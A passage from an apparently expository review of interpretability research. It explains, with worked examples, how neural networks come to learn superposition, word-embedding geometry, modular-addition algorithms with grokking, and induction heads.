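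dw₁/dt = w₁(1 − w₁²)

Both weights reach length 1, and the loss falls all the way. So in this case, at least, gradient descent has a downhill path to superposition. If the weights start with the same sign, each feature also activates the other's output, and the equation becomes

dw₁/dt = w₁(1 − w₁² − w₂²)

The equation for w₂ is the same with the weights exchanged. Both weights stop growing when w₁² + w₂² = 1. If they started equal, the network has stored only the sum of the features. At p = 0.01 its error is about 0.0099, no better than storing one feature, although another arrangement has 50 times less error. If the starting weights had random signs, this would happen in about half of all runs.

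In a space with more dimensions, one vector can rotate around another instead of having to pass through it. This is consistent with Elhage and colleagues' remark that networks with two hidden dimensions were much harder to train than networks with three. For some of their diagrams, they fitted each network several times and kept the best, and for one set of five-neuron networks they trained 1,000 copies of each. They say typical results were often similar to the best ones, but these diagrams are still better evidence about what is optimal than about what a single training run will produce.

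Training can also make features share a neuron when there is plenty of room. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity (a polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several unrelated features). They trained a network much like Elhage's, but with at least as many hidden neurons as features and a penalty λ on the absolute size of the weights. While interference is weak, the weight from a feature to neuron k changes at a rate of

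d|wₖ|/dt = (1 − ‖w‖²)|wₖ| − λ

up to a constant factor, where w is the feature's whole vector. Growth is proportional to the weight's size, but the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. If 1 − ‖w‖² is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, a weight of 0.2 grows at 0.01 per unit of time, while a weight of 0.05 shrinks at 0.005. Eventually only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

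With m neurons, two features have a 1 in m chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere and only the larger one stays on the neuron. If the signs are opposite, which happens about half the time, the ReLU at the output removes the interference and both features stay. Among n features there are about n²/2 pairs, so we expect about n²/4m shared neurons. For 256 features, that is about 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and about 4 in a layer of 4,096. The experiments matched this trend. An arrangement with one neuron per feature would have done just as well, so the optimum does not require sharing.

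This network received only one feature at a time, however, so sharing didn't increase its loss. If dogs and aeroplanes shared a neuron with opposite signs, they would cancel out in a photograph of both. For independent features, the added loss is again 2p² per pair, so separating common features reduces the loss much more than separating rare ones. Since most unrelated features seldom occur together, accidental sharing is plausible in real networks, though the toy experiments can't show how common it is.

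The car feature that InceptionV1 spreads over dog neurons could therefore result from a shortage of neurons or from an accident. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes the general point that a neuron's mixed responses don't reveal their cause. Showing that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions requires counting how many can be recovered from it. Training with other seeds would also help, because accidental pairings should change from run to run, while pairings that depend on which features occur together should tend to recur.

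### Word statistics as a target

The toy models start from features chosen by the experimenter. For word embeddings, which give each word in a vocabulary one vector, theorists can calculate the geometry from ordinary text. Word2vec, an embedding method from 2013, adjusts the vectors so that words that often appear near each other have large dot products. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced its loss with a polynomial approximation and fixed how much each pair of words counts. Training then amounts to making every dot product wᵢ · wⱼ match a number computed from the text:

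Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Pᵢ is how often word i occurs, and Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur near each other. Mᵢⱼ is 0 if the two words occur near each other as often as chance would predict, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do.

Take the four seasons, and suppose that M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones (numbers picked for illustration). The matrix M has three kinds of eigenvector:

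- one that is the same for all four seasons, with an eigenvalue of 2.2
- two that trace a ring, putting the seasons in order at the corners of a square, with an eigenvalue of 0.8 each
- one that alternates up and down from season to season, with an eigenvalue of 0.2

Each eigenvector becomes one direction in the embedding, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. The ring's two axes are equally strong because shifting every season forward by one leaves M unchanged. The alternating direction bends the ring into a saddle.

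The same eigenvalues determine when each part arises. From small starting weights, a direction with eigenvalue λ emerges at about

t = (1/λ) ln(λ/s²)

where s² is its starting variance. With s² = 0.001, the common direction emerges at 3.5, the ring at 8.4 and the saddle at 26.5. An embedding with only three dimensions would have the ring but never the saddle. This is the logistic growth of a deep linear network again, but here the inputs need not be whitened, and the theory covers starting weights that aren't aligned with the eigenvectors.

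Karkada and colleagues trained these models on 2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The learned directions and the course of training closely resembled those of the original word2vec, and each of the strongest directions corresponded to a recognisable topic. But their solution only works for particular weightings of the word pairs. Under most other weightings, nobody knows which directions the model would learn or when it would learn them.

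The loss affects the order in which a model learns features more than it affects their final directions. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies similar mathematics to a simplified model that predicts the next word, and finds that concepts emerge as principal components of the training statistics. When the researchers reweighted the squared loss, the model learned all the components at the same time.

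### Why the months form a ring

Real months behave much like the invented seasons. The key assumption in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) is that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. For example, January and February occur together as often as July and August. Shifting the calendar therefore leaves the statistics unchanged, and every matrix with this symmetry has sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors. The slowest waves, which complete one cycle a year, form the main ring, and faster waves add ripples to it.

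The radius of each ring depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls off with the time between two months. In Wikipedia, the amount by which co-occurrence exceeds chance falls off roughly exponentially. If it shrank by a factor of e every six months, the ring that goes round twice a year would have about half the radius of the main ring, which goes round once. This explains why the months look like a circle when plotted in two dimensions, and why ripples appear when a third is added.

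Years don't repeat, so they form an open, rippled curve instead. A linear readout can still recover the year, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and adding more waves improves the approximation. For places, the theory predicts waves that vary slowly across the map.

Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with word embeddings and with the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The months formed a ring in both, and the years formed the predicted kind of curve. The representations of US states varied slowly across the map, as expected, in both and in EmbeddingGemma, a text-embedding model. The theory generally predicted the relative sizes and frequencies of the waves correctly, but usually not their absolute size.

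Some of the deviations have clear causes. The curve formed by the years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia discusses them so much. Gemma splits years into separate digits, so years with the same final digits have similar activations. The strongest direction for the states reflected whether a name had two tokens, as "New York" does, so the researchers left it out of their comparison. Text statistics are therefore not the only influence on a language model's geometry.

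Their most informative experiment removed the direct evidence for the ring by altering the Wikipedia statistics so that every pair of months co-occurred only as often as chance would predict. The months still formed a ring in the right order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings of a 25,000-word vocabulary. The information came from other words, such as "ski", which occurs near "December" more than near "August", and "beach", for which the reverse is true. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the ring, but the numbers from "one" to "seventeen" were not. According to the theory, the ring survives because its eigenvalue grows with the number of seasonal words. When there are many such words, changing the 144 entries for pairs of months has little effect on it.

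This is good causal evidence about word embeddings, but the evidence about Gemma consists only of a resemblance. A direct test would be to train language models on texts with altered seasonal patterns and check whether the ring changes as predicted. The theory also gives each word a single vector, while a language model's vector for a word depends on context. If a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, Gemma's representation of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer, which fixed word statistics can't explain. The theory doesn't explain the geometry that other researchers have found for hierarchical concepts either.

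### Chords and stars

The same argument works for symmetries other than shifts along a calendar. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) prove a general version in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* using group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. If a set of transformations leaves a word family's statistics unchanged, the family's embedding consists of patterns that depend on that set. These patterns are sine and cosine waves for shifts around a calendar, and spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere, for rotations of a sphere.

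For a new test case, they counted how often the 24 major and minor triads (three-note chords) occur near each other in 371 Bach chorales. Two operations relate these chords. Transposition moves every note by the same interval, and inversion swaps major and minor chords. A model of the counts with only transposition symmetry had 26 free parameters and explained 83.0 percent of the variation. Adding inversion symmetry reduced the free parameters to 19, and the model still explained 82.2 percent, so the counts nearly have both symmetries. The theory then predicts that the embeddings form two interleaved rings, one of major chords and one of minor chords. After rotation to align them, the predicted and actual embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

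The corresponding figure for ChordBERT, a neural network trained on chord sequences, was 0.91. However, the researchers based that prediction on dot products between ChordBERT's own activations, not on counts from its training data. The result therefore supports the claim that the network's geometry has the symmetry, but not that the symmetry came from the statistics of the training data.

In five of seven language models, the activations for stars and other celestial objects matched spherical harmonics. Embeddings trained on four old astronomy books also placed the objects roughly where they are in the sky, with an average cosine of 0.55. The match is modest, but Storan and colleagues calculate that even a perfectly symmetrical sky would give a similar figure with so little text.

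### Why concepts form parallel directions

Some geometry is straight rather than curved. In word embeddings, the step from "man" to "woman" is nearly parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". Karkada and colleagues describe a 2025 explanation by Korchinski and others that also starts from the statistics of the text. In this explanation, text depends on several nearly independent yes-or-no attributes. If being female, for example, changes a word's associations in about the same way for royalty as for commoners, then both pairs of words differ by about the same vector.

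*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) puts more weight on how gradient descent behaves. One of its proofs begins with vectors that are perpendicular and equally long, and shows that they grow without limit as the loss falls to zero. A simplified case suggests how such growth could make a concept linear. Suppose a model has to choose between "he" and "she", and the difference between the output vectors for those words is a fixed vector δ of length 1. Let Δ₁ be the difference between the model's activations after "king" and after "queen", and Δ₂ the difference after "actor" and after "actress". For each pair, take the loss ln(1 + exp(−Δ · δ)), which is low when Δ points strongly along δ. Gradient flow gives

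dΔ/dt = δ / (1 + exp(Δ · δ))

Each difference changes only along δ. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ start with length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to δ, their cosine rises from 0 to about 0.83 at t = 10 and about 0.98 at t = 1,000. The two differences become nearly parallel because they receive the same push along δ for long enough, even if the words have little else in common.

But gradient descent keeps pushing the directions toward parallel only while the model can lower its loss by becoming more confident. In real text, the next word is seldom certain. If "he" were right 90 percent of the time after "king" and "actor", and "she" equally often after the other two words, each difference would stop growing when Δ · δ reached ln 9, or about 2.2. The directions would then be similar but not parallel, with a cosine of 0.83. The two explanations are compatible, since the statistics determine which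 distinctions matter for prediction, and gradient descent may align the directions for those distinctions further than the statistics require.

### Do separately trained models agree?

Feature geometry would differ between models trained with different seeds if the starting weights determined it, but should be similar even across architectures if the data did. Months form a ring in both simple word embeddings and Gemma, which favours the data as the explanation. Simon and colleagues list common representations across models among the universal phenomena that a theory of deep learning should explain.

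How similar two models are, however, depends on how we measure it. Take the embedding of the four seasons, with eigenvalues of 0.8 for the ring and 0.2 for the alternating direction, and imagine a second model with these values exchanged. If our measure ignores any difference that a linear map can remove, the two models match perfectly. If we compare the dot products between seasons, after subtracting the average vector, their similarity is only 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. If we compare each season's nearest neighbours, the models share none. For example, spring is closest to summer and winter in the first model, but to autumn in the second. Both models contain the same waves, but different ones dominate.

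High scores can also arise by chance, because most measures first align the two models in some way. For the months, Storan and colleagues reported a cosine of 0.96 between prediction and embedding, but shuffling the names of the months still gave 0.35 on average, so 0.35 is the baseline. More flexible measures have a higher baseline. With only 12 months in a space of thousands of dimensions, some linear map will match almost any two arrangements exactly. A perfect score would then be evidence of convergence only if the same map also worked for words that the researchers had not used to fit it.

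## How do features arise and interact in a network that learns modular addition?

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. The numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and then start again at 0, so when p = 7, 5 + 4 is 2. Small networks can learn modular addition from examples, and it is one of the few tasks for which researchers have worked out in detail both what the trained network computes and how training might produce that computation.

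### Adding with waves

Networks usually solve the task by placing the numbers on a circle. The number a goes at the angle 2πka/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers wind round the circle. The coordinates of a are cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), which researchers call Fourier features because they rise and fall in waves as a increases.

Adding two numbers now means adding two angles. The network stores coordinates rather than angles, but it can combine them by multiplication. If A and B are the angles of the two inputs, then

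cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

With p = 7 and k = 1, the number 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43). The formulas give (−0.22, 0.97) for their sum, which is the position of 2. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 7, because a full turn returns to the same point.

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c the score

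cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

With a single frequency, the right answer scores 1. For p = 7 and k = 1, the nearest wrong answers score 0.62. If the network also uses k = 2 and adds the two scores, the right answer gets 2 and the best wrong answer gets 0.40. With k = 3 as well, the right answer gets 3 and every wrong answer gets −0.5. Extra frequencies matter more when p is large. With p = 113, a single frequency gives the nearest wrong answer a score of 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1.

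### The evidence that a transformer does this

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They set p = 113 and trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was a separate token, so the input did not indicate that the numbers could be arranged in a circle, or even that 5 comes after 4.

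The trained network mainly used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the cosine scores at these frequencies accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's raw scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from waves of one frequency and products of two such waves explained over 85 percent of the variation in activation.

The researchers then tested the account by altering the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent. They also found ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing these ten raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing at random (about 4.73).

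This is much stronger evidence than a typical attribution graph provides for a language model, because it covers every possible input and because replacing parts of the network with explicit formulas does little or no harm. But it describes only one algorithm in one kind of network.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers with p = 59. One had ordinary attention and used the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. The other had constant attention, so it could only combine its inputs with fixed weights. Its embeddings of the numbers still formed circles, but it added the numbers differently.

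The second algorithm, the Pizza, starts by averaging the positions of the two inputs. The midpoint of two points on a circle lies on the line at angle (A + B)/2, so its direction gives the sum. ReLU neurons can extract this direction without multiplying the inputs together. However, the midpoint moves closer to the centre as the inputs move apart, which weakens the signal. The score for c becomes

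|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the Pizza algorithm can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Other frequencies can compensate for this. For example, with p = 7 and inputs 3 apart, the first factor is only 0.22 at frequency k = 1 but 0.90 at k = 2.

Several tests distinguish the two algorithms. In the Pizza algorithm, a small change to the position of a affects the output in the same way as an identical change to b, because only their average matters. The cosine similarity between the two effects was 0.99 in the network with constant attention and 0.33 in the ordinary one. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained over 99 percent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 percent.

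Other networks used arrangements that weren't circles, or ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel. Zhong and colleagues report that networks switch sharply between Clock and Pizza as network width and attention strength vary, and that changing only the starting weights can also lead to a different algorithm. So knowing the task and the training data isn't enough to predict the algorithm.

It is debatable how different the two algorithms are. In 2025, McCracken and colleagues proposed that a single abstract algorithm underlies the networks' solutions to modular addition. The score formulas partly support this view because they differ only by the factor that depends on a − b. But that factor determines which sums are hard for a network, and the two algorithms need different operations inside the network. It therefore makes sense to treat the algorithms as separate when predicting errors or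 explaining how they form.

### Grokking

These networks often show grokking during training. They reach perfect accuracy on their training examples early, but their accuracy on other examples rises sharply only much later. In Nanda's main experiment, the rise came after roughly 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, and it can also occur in the search for a hidden direction.

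From the accuracy alone, one might conclude that the network found the algorithm suddenly. Nanda and colleagues checked this with two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour. Both measures use the five frequencies of the finished network:

- Restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only the waves in a + b at those five frequencies. It falls as the addition circuit improves.
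- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the output lacks those five frequencies. It stays low if the network has memorised the answers by other means, and rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit.

Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide training into three phases, which they call memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised its training examples without using the five frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the circuit was forming although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The sudden improvement on new examples came in the third phase, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost what remained of its memorised solution.

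They attribute the last two phases to weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Once the network fits its training examples, it can barely reduce the loss further, but it can still reduce the penalty by moving to a solution with smaller weights. The total size of the weights fell throughout circuit formation and faster during cleanup. Weaker weight decay delayed grokking considerably, and without weight decay or another form of regularisation these networks didn't grok at all. This is good causal evidence that regularisation mattered in their set-up, although it doesn't explain why the solution with small weights consists of waves.

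*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a related explanation by Vikrant Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a general one that needs smaller weights for the same output. The memorising circuit needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, but the general circuit does not, so the general circuit should win only if there are enough examples. Varma's group therefore predicted that a network could lose its general solution if training continued on too few examples, and their experiments confirmed this.

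### Why waves have the largest margin

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains the waves by the solution that training should eventually reach. The margin on an example is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong one. A network's margin is its smallest margin on any example, after we rescale its weights to a fixed total size. Consider the solution that minimises the usual classification loss plus a penalty on the weights. According to an earlier theorem, its margin approaches the largest possible as the penalty shrinks to zero. So if training finds that solution, we can work out the features without following training.

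They consider a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Each neuron has a list of weights u for the first number, v for the second and w for the answers, and its contribution to the score of c is

(u_a + v_b)² w_c

We can write each list as a sum of waves. The neuron's contribution to the margin, averaged over all pairs of inputs, is then proportional to a sum with one term for each frequency. If the waves line up, each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in u, v and w.

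This product favours neurons with one frequency. A neuron with strength 1 in each list at a single frequency contributes 1. Splitting the same total squared weight equally between two frequencies lowers each strength to 0.71 and each product to 0.35, so the neuron contributes 0.71 in total.

The whole network, however, does best with every frequency. Suppose p = 7 and the right answer's score is fixed at 1. Its margin over the best wrong answer is 0.38 if one frequency supplies the whole score, 0.80 if two contribute equally, and 1.17 if all three do. Morwani and colleagues prove that in any network with the largest margin, every active neuron uses one frequency and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. Networks with other features can also fit all the data, but with smaller margins.

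The theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons, training on every possible input pair, and an unusual weight penalty that sums the cubes of the neurons' weight norms. In networks trained with this penalty, the margin approached the predicted maximum and nearly every neuron had a single frequency. In a ReLU network trained with the ordinary penalty, a typical neuron had about 90 percent of its strength in one frequency.

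The prediction that every frequency appears is less reliable, since Nanda's transformer used five of 56 frequencies. The penalty could be part of the reason, because the cubic penalty doesn't increase when the same output is spread over more neurons, while the ordinary squared penalty does. The transformer also had a different architecture and was trained on fewer than a third of the pairs. We can't tell from a theorem about the best solution when each feature forms, or whether gradient descent reaches that solution.

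### How one frequency wins in a neuron

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead follows the weights from the start of training. Each neuron applies the same input weights to both numbers and adds the results. In the mathematical analysis, it then squares the sum.

Random starting weights contain every frequency. For each frequency in a neuron, let α and β be the strengths of its waves in the input and output weights, and let φ and ψ be their phases (how far each wave is shifted). Squaring the sum of the two input waves produces a wave in a + b with phase 2φ. The output weights match this wave best when ψ = 2φ, so D = 2φ − ψ measures the misalignment.

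While all the weights are tiny, the network gives every answer almost the same probability. The neurons then don't affect one another, and neither do the frequencies within a neuron. With a suitable unit of time, gradient flow gives

dα/dt = 2αβ cos D

dβ/dt = α² cos D

dD/dt = −(4β + α²/β) sin D

The last equation combines their equations for the two phases. It shows D moving towards zero, which raises cos D and makes α and β grow faster. Larger α and β then correct the misalignment faster. If α and β start equal, sin D falls to a fourteenth of its starting value by the time β doubles.

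Small differences at the start therefore become large. Suppose two frequencies in the same neuron start with equal strength, but one has D = 0 and the other has D = 60 degrees. Solving the equations shows that when β has grown a hundredfold for the first, it has grown only about ninefold for the second. A difference in starting strength has a similar effect. If both frequencies start aligned but the first is 10 percent stronger, the second has grown about eightfold when the first has grown a hundredfold. The frequencies compete only in the sense that one outgrows the other, since neither slows the other down.

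In experiments with p = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons, every neuron ended up with one dominant frequency and ψ close to 2φ. Together, the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. Each neuron's output also contains unwanted waves that depend on its phase, but these cancel when the phases are spread evenly around the circle. Even then, the answers 2a and 2b receive half as much extra score as the right answer. The cause is the square of the factor that weakens the Pizza, so this network's method is closer to the Pizza than to the Clock.

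The proofs cover only early training on all possible pairs, with squaring neurons and very small starting weights. The result about competition also assumes that all the frequencies in a neuron start with equal strength, so the best-aligned one becomes dominant. He and colleagues note that networks of squaring neurons often train badly in practice because a few neurons grow much faster than the rest. For ReLU neurons, they show that the gradient spreads weakly to multiples of the dominant frequency, falling to about a ninth at three times that frequency.

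Their analysis explains how a neuron gets its frequency, but not why Nanda's transformer kept only five frequencies. All parts of that transformer use the same embedding of each number, so frequencies might compete across the whole network, which equations for independent neurons can't capture. Their analysis also doesn't predict the order in which frequencies appear across the network, but Alternating Gradient Flows, discussed earlier, does.

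He and colleagues also trained on 75 percent of the pairs to study grokking, and the phases differed somewhat from Nanda's. By the end of memorisation, accuracy on the test pairs had already reached about 70 percent. This wasn't real generalisation, because the network can't distinguish a + b from b + a, and about 72 percent of the test pairs were reversed copies of training pairs. Single frequencies had also begun to stand out in the neurons by then. The weights kept growing while the test loss fell sharply, whereas in Nanda's run they shrank during both circuit formation and cleanup. Weight decay still helped by removing weaker frequencies, but a falling total weight is evidently not a reliable sign that a general circuit is forming.

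### The same features without a neural network

*Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) examined how the Recursive Feature Machine, the kernel method described earlier, groks modular addition. With p = 61, the machine fitted the training data perfectly at every iteration. For about eight iterations, its accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero and its test loss hardly changed. Its accuracy then rose quickly to 100 percent.

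The features had been improving all along. In the matrix that stretches the inputs, the block linking the two numbers gradually became circulant, meaning each entry depends only on the difference between two numbers, counted around the circle. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves, as with the months of the year. Neural networks trained on the same task developed the same structure.

Mallinar and colleagues then supplied the structure in advance by transforming the inputs with a random circulant matrix. They trained neural networks on 17.5 percent of the pairs. These networks reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks with ordinary inputs hadn't reached it after 3,000. This supports the idea that networks spend most of the wait before grokking forming features. It also shows that a network doesn't need one particular set of waves, since the matrix was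 random apart from its circulant structure.

Mallinar and colleagues conclude that no general explanation of grokking can rely on weight decay, gradient descent or a change from lazy to rich training, since the kernel method has none of these. They are right about a fully general explanation, but weight decay may still drive grokking in a transformer, because different processes can produce the same features. The kernel result is more useful for explaining why the features are waves. Two very different learning methods produced them, which suggests that the symmetry of addition matters more than the details of either method.

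### How much did knowing the algorithm help?

Researchers who knew the algorithm knew what to look for during training. Without knowing the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues couldn't have calculated restricted or excluded loss, and nothing would have seemed to happen during the long flat stretch in the ordinary losses. Knowing the algorithm also gave theorists a precise fact to explain. Morwani and colleagues set out to derive the waves that Nanda's group had found, and He and colleagues wrote their equations in terms of those waves.

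But some of the progress can be measured without understanding what the network computes. Mallinar's group also measured how closely the features at each stage resembled the final ones, using only a comparison of matrices. This requires a finished network. The similarity rose steadily before test accuracy did, both in the kernel method and in neural networks. Nanda's measures have the advantage of separating the general circuit from the memorised answers, which a similarity score can't do.

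Both kinds of measure depend on the finished network, so they can't predict grokking. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when it will happen. Finding the algorithm also didn't show what caused the network to learn it. The evidence for weight decay's role came from training networks with less of it, and the explanation of how a neuron gets its frequency came from the equations of gradient flow.

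### From clock arithmetic to natural data

The delay may not be common outside such tasks. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that researchers have observed grokking in only a limited number of classification tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work that produced it on other kinds of data, partly by controlling the size of the starting weights. Even in modular addition, Nanda and colleagues found that the gap between training and test loss disappears when the network trains on enough examples. Language models see much of their text only once or a few times, so there is less reason to expect a long delay between memorising and generalising.

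The more general lesson that a feature can develop gradually while the loss hardly changes is more likely to carry over, since it also holds for linear networks and for networks trained to find a hidden direction. The argument from symmetry should carry over where the data have a similar symmetry, as the months do, but nothing obvious would play the same role for a wheel detector. A large model also has many circuits forming at once, and Nanda and colleagues warn that analyzing just one took a great deal of manual work.

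Even a small change to the task can make the features hard to recognise. When Mallinar and colleagues trained a model on modular multiplication, the matrix of learned features showed no obvious pattern within its blocks until they reordered the numbers as powers of one number. With p = 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and multiplying two numbers means adding their positions in this list. The researchers knew this reordering from group theory, but nobody knows of an equivalent for most features of natural text or photographs.

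## How does a language model come to copy repeated patterns?

When an unfamiliar name appears a second time in a text, a language model can often complete it from the first few letters. One circuit that makes this possible is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Models learn copying from ordinary text, unlike modular addition, and researchers have studied both how the finished circuit works and how training produces it.

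### Two heads and four tokens

Suppose a text begins "Pellwick and Pell", and the model splits it into the tokens "Pell", "wick", "and" and "Pell". The model has never seen this name, so its weights can't store the fact that "wick" follows "Pell". Two attention heads in different layers can still work it out:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "wick" now carries the mark "preceded by Pell", and the position of "and" carries "preceded by wick".
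2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "Pell", with these marks. It finds a match at the position of "wick".
3. The induction head copies the token at that position to the output, which raises the score of "wick" as the next token.

Suppose the match score is 4 at "wick" and 0 at the other three positions. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, so "wick" gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or about 95 percent of the attention. If the head adds five times each token's attention weight to that token's output score, "wick" gains 4.7 and "and" gains less than 0.1.

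The same rule works for any pair of tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help. An ordinary transformer with a single attention layer can't apply the rule, because its key at "wick" contains no information about the token before it.

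This explains how the heads interact, but it makes their formation look unlikely. The marks don't help with copying until a later head uses them, and finding the right position doesn't help until that head can also copy what is there.

### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, with one training run for each. The largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In-context learning is the ability to use earlier text to predict later text without changing the weights. The researchers measured it by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th.

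In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 until a narrow window early in training. It then rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The window ran from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, although the researchers also give 1 to 3 billion for their small models.

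Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump where the loss fell unusually steeply. The researchers call this transition a phase change. In the ordinary one-layer models, induction heads never formed and little in-context learning developed.

Changes in individual predictions also fit the explanation. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models got better at finishing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". An induction head would cause this mistake because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

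However, this coincidence in timing doesn't prove that one change caused the other. The models might have learned at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would let induction heads and other mechanisms form at the same time. The timing is also less precise for the larger models, because the researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each run.

They tested the connection by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" version, each head replaces the key kⱼ at position j with

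k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. The key at "wick" now includes part of the key for "Pell", so one layer is enough to build an induction head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that this intervention tests the causal claim in a way that evidence about timing can't. But smearing gives every head access to the previous token, which could also help mechanisms other than induction.

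### Small models and large ones

The strongest evidence about what induction heads do comes from ablation in small models. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small transformers without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. Removing the heads from small models with MLPs also reduced in-context learning, but how much of it the heads account for is less certain, because attention and MLPs can produce it together.

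They had no ablations for their full-scale series of models, which had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In the largest model, they found heads that met the definition of an induction head and also matched more abstract patterns. One matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another was given lines such as "July bird" or "blue pear", each labeled with a number for its type of pair. It directed about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines of the same type.

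These heads suggest that the same mechanism can match similar tokens as well as identical ones. But they are a few selected examples, and they don't show how much of the large model's in-context learning depends on such heads. The researchers describe their evidence for that dependence as correlational.

### Holding activations fixed during training

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs to find out why the change is abrupt. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network had to copy the right one from the context.

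Two of the five possible labels appeared in the sequence. The network first learned to choose between those two, which made it right half the time. After a plateau, its accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed.

Ablating the finished network gave a misleading picture of these heads. Removing the strongest one left accuracy at about 98 percent because the weaker heads together could do its job, and removing any other single head in its layer had almost no effect. Testing heads one at a time therefore made each look dispensable. Removing all the heads in that layer except the strongest also left accuracy at about 98 percent. Networks trained from the start with only one head in the second layer learned the task too, but more slowly, so the extra heads had helped during training even though the finished network hardly needed them.

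The main experiments used a method the researchers call clamping. They supplied the correct result of one step of the circuit throughout training and let gradient descent learn the rest. A simple calculation shows what this can reveal. Suppose a circuit has three parts with strengths a, b and c, and its output is their product, which should equal 1. With the loss ½(1 − abc)², gradient flow gives

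da/dt = (1 − abc)bc

Each part grows at a rate that depends on the other two, as when a network learns the product of three inputs, so it grows slowly while they are weak. If all three strengths, a, b and c, start at 0.1, a takes 8.1 units of time to reach 0.5 and spends most of that time near its starting value. If we hold c at 1, a and b take 1.7 units and still speed up as they grow. If we hold both b and c at 1, a takes 0.6 units and its growth only slows down, so no part is abrupt by itself.

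Singh and colleagues found this pattern in the transformer. When they supplied an ideal first layer, the network still changed abruptly, though over about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. When they also supplied the copying step, the loss fell much more smoothly. The curve was also smooth when they supplied the right attention pattern in the second layer, which left only copying to be learned. They conclude that the previous-token, matching and copying steps form together to produce the transition. Earlier researchers had mostly studied the first two.

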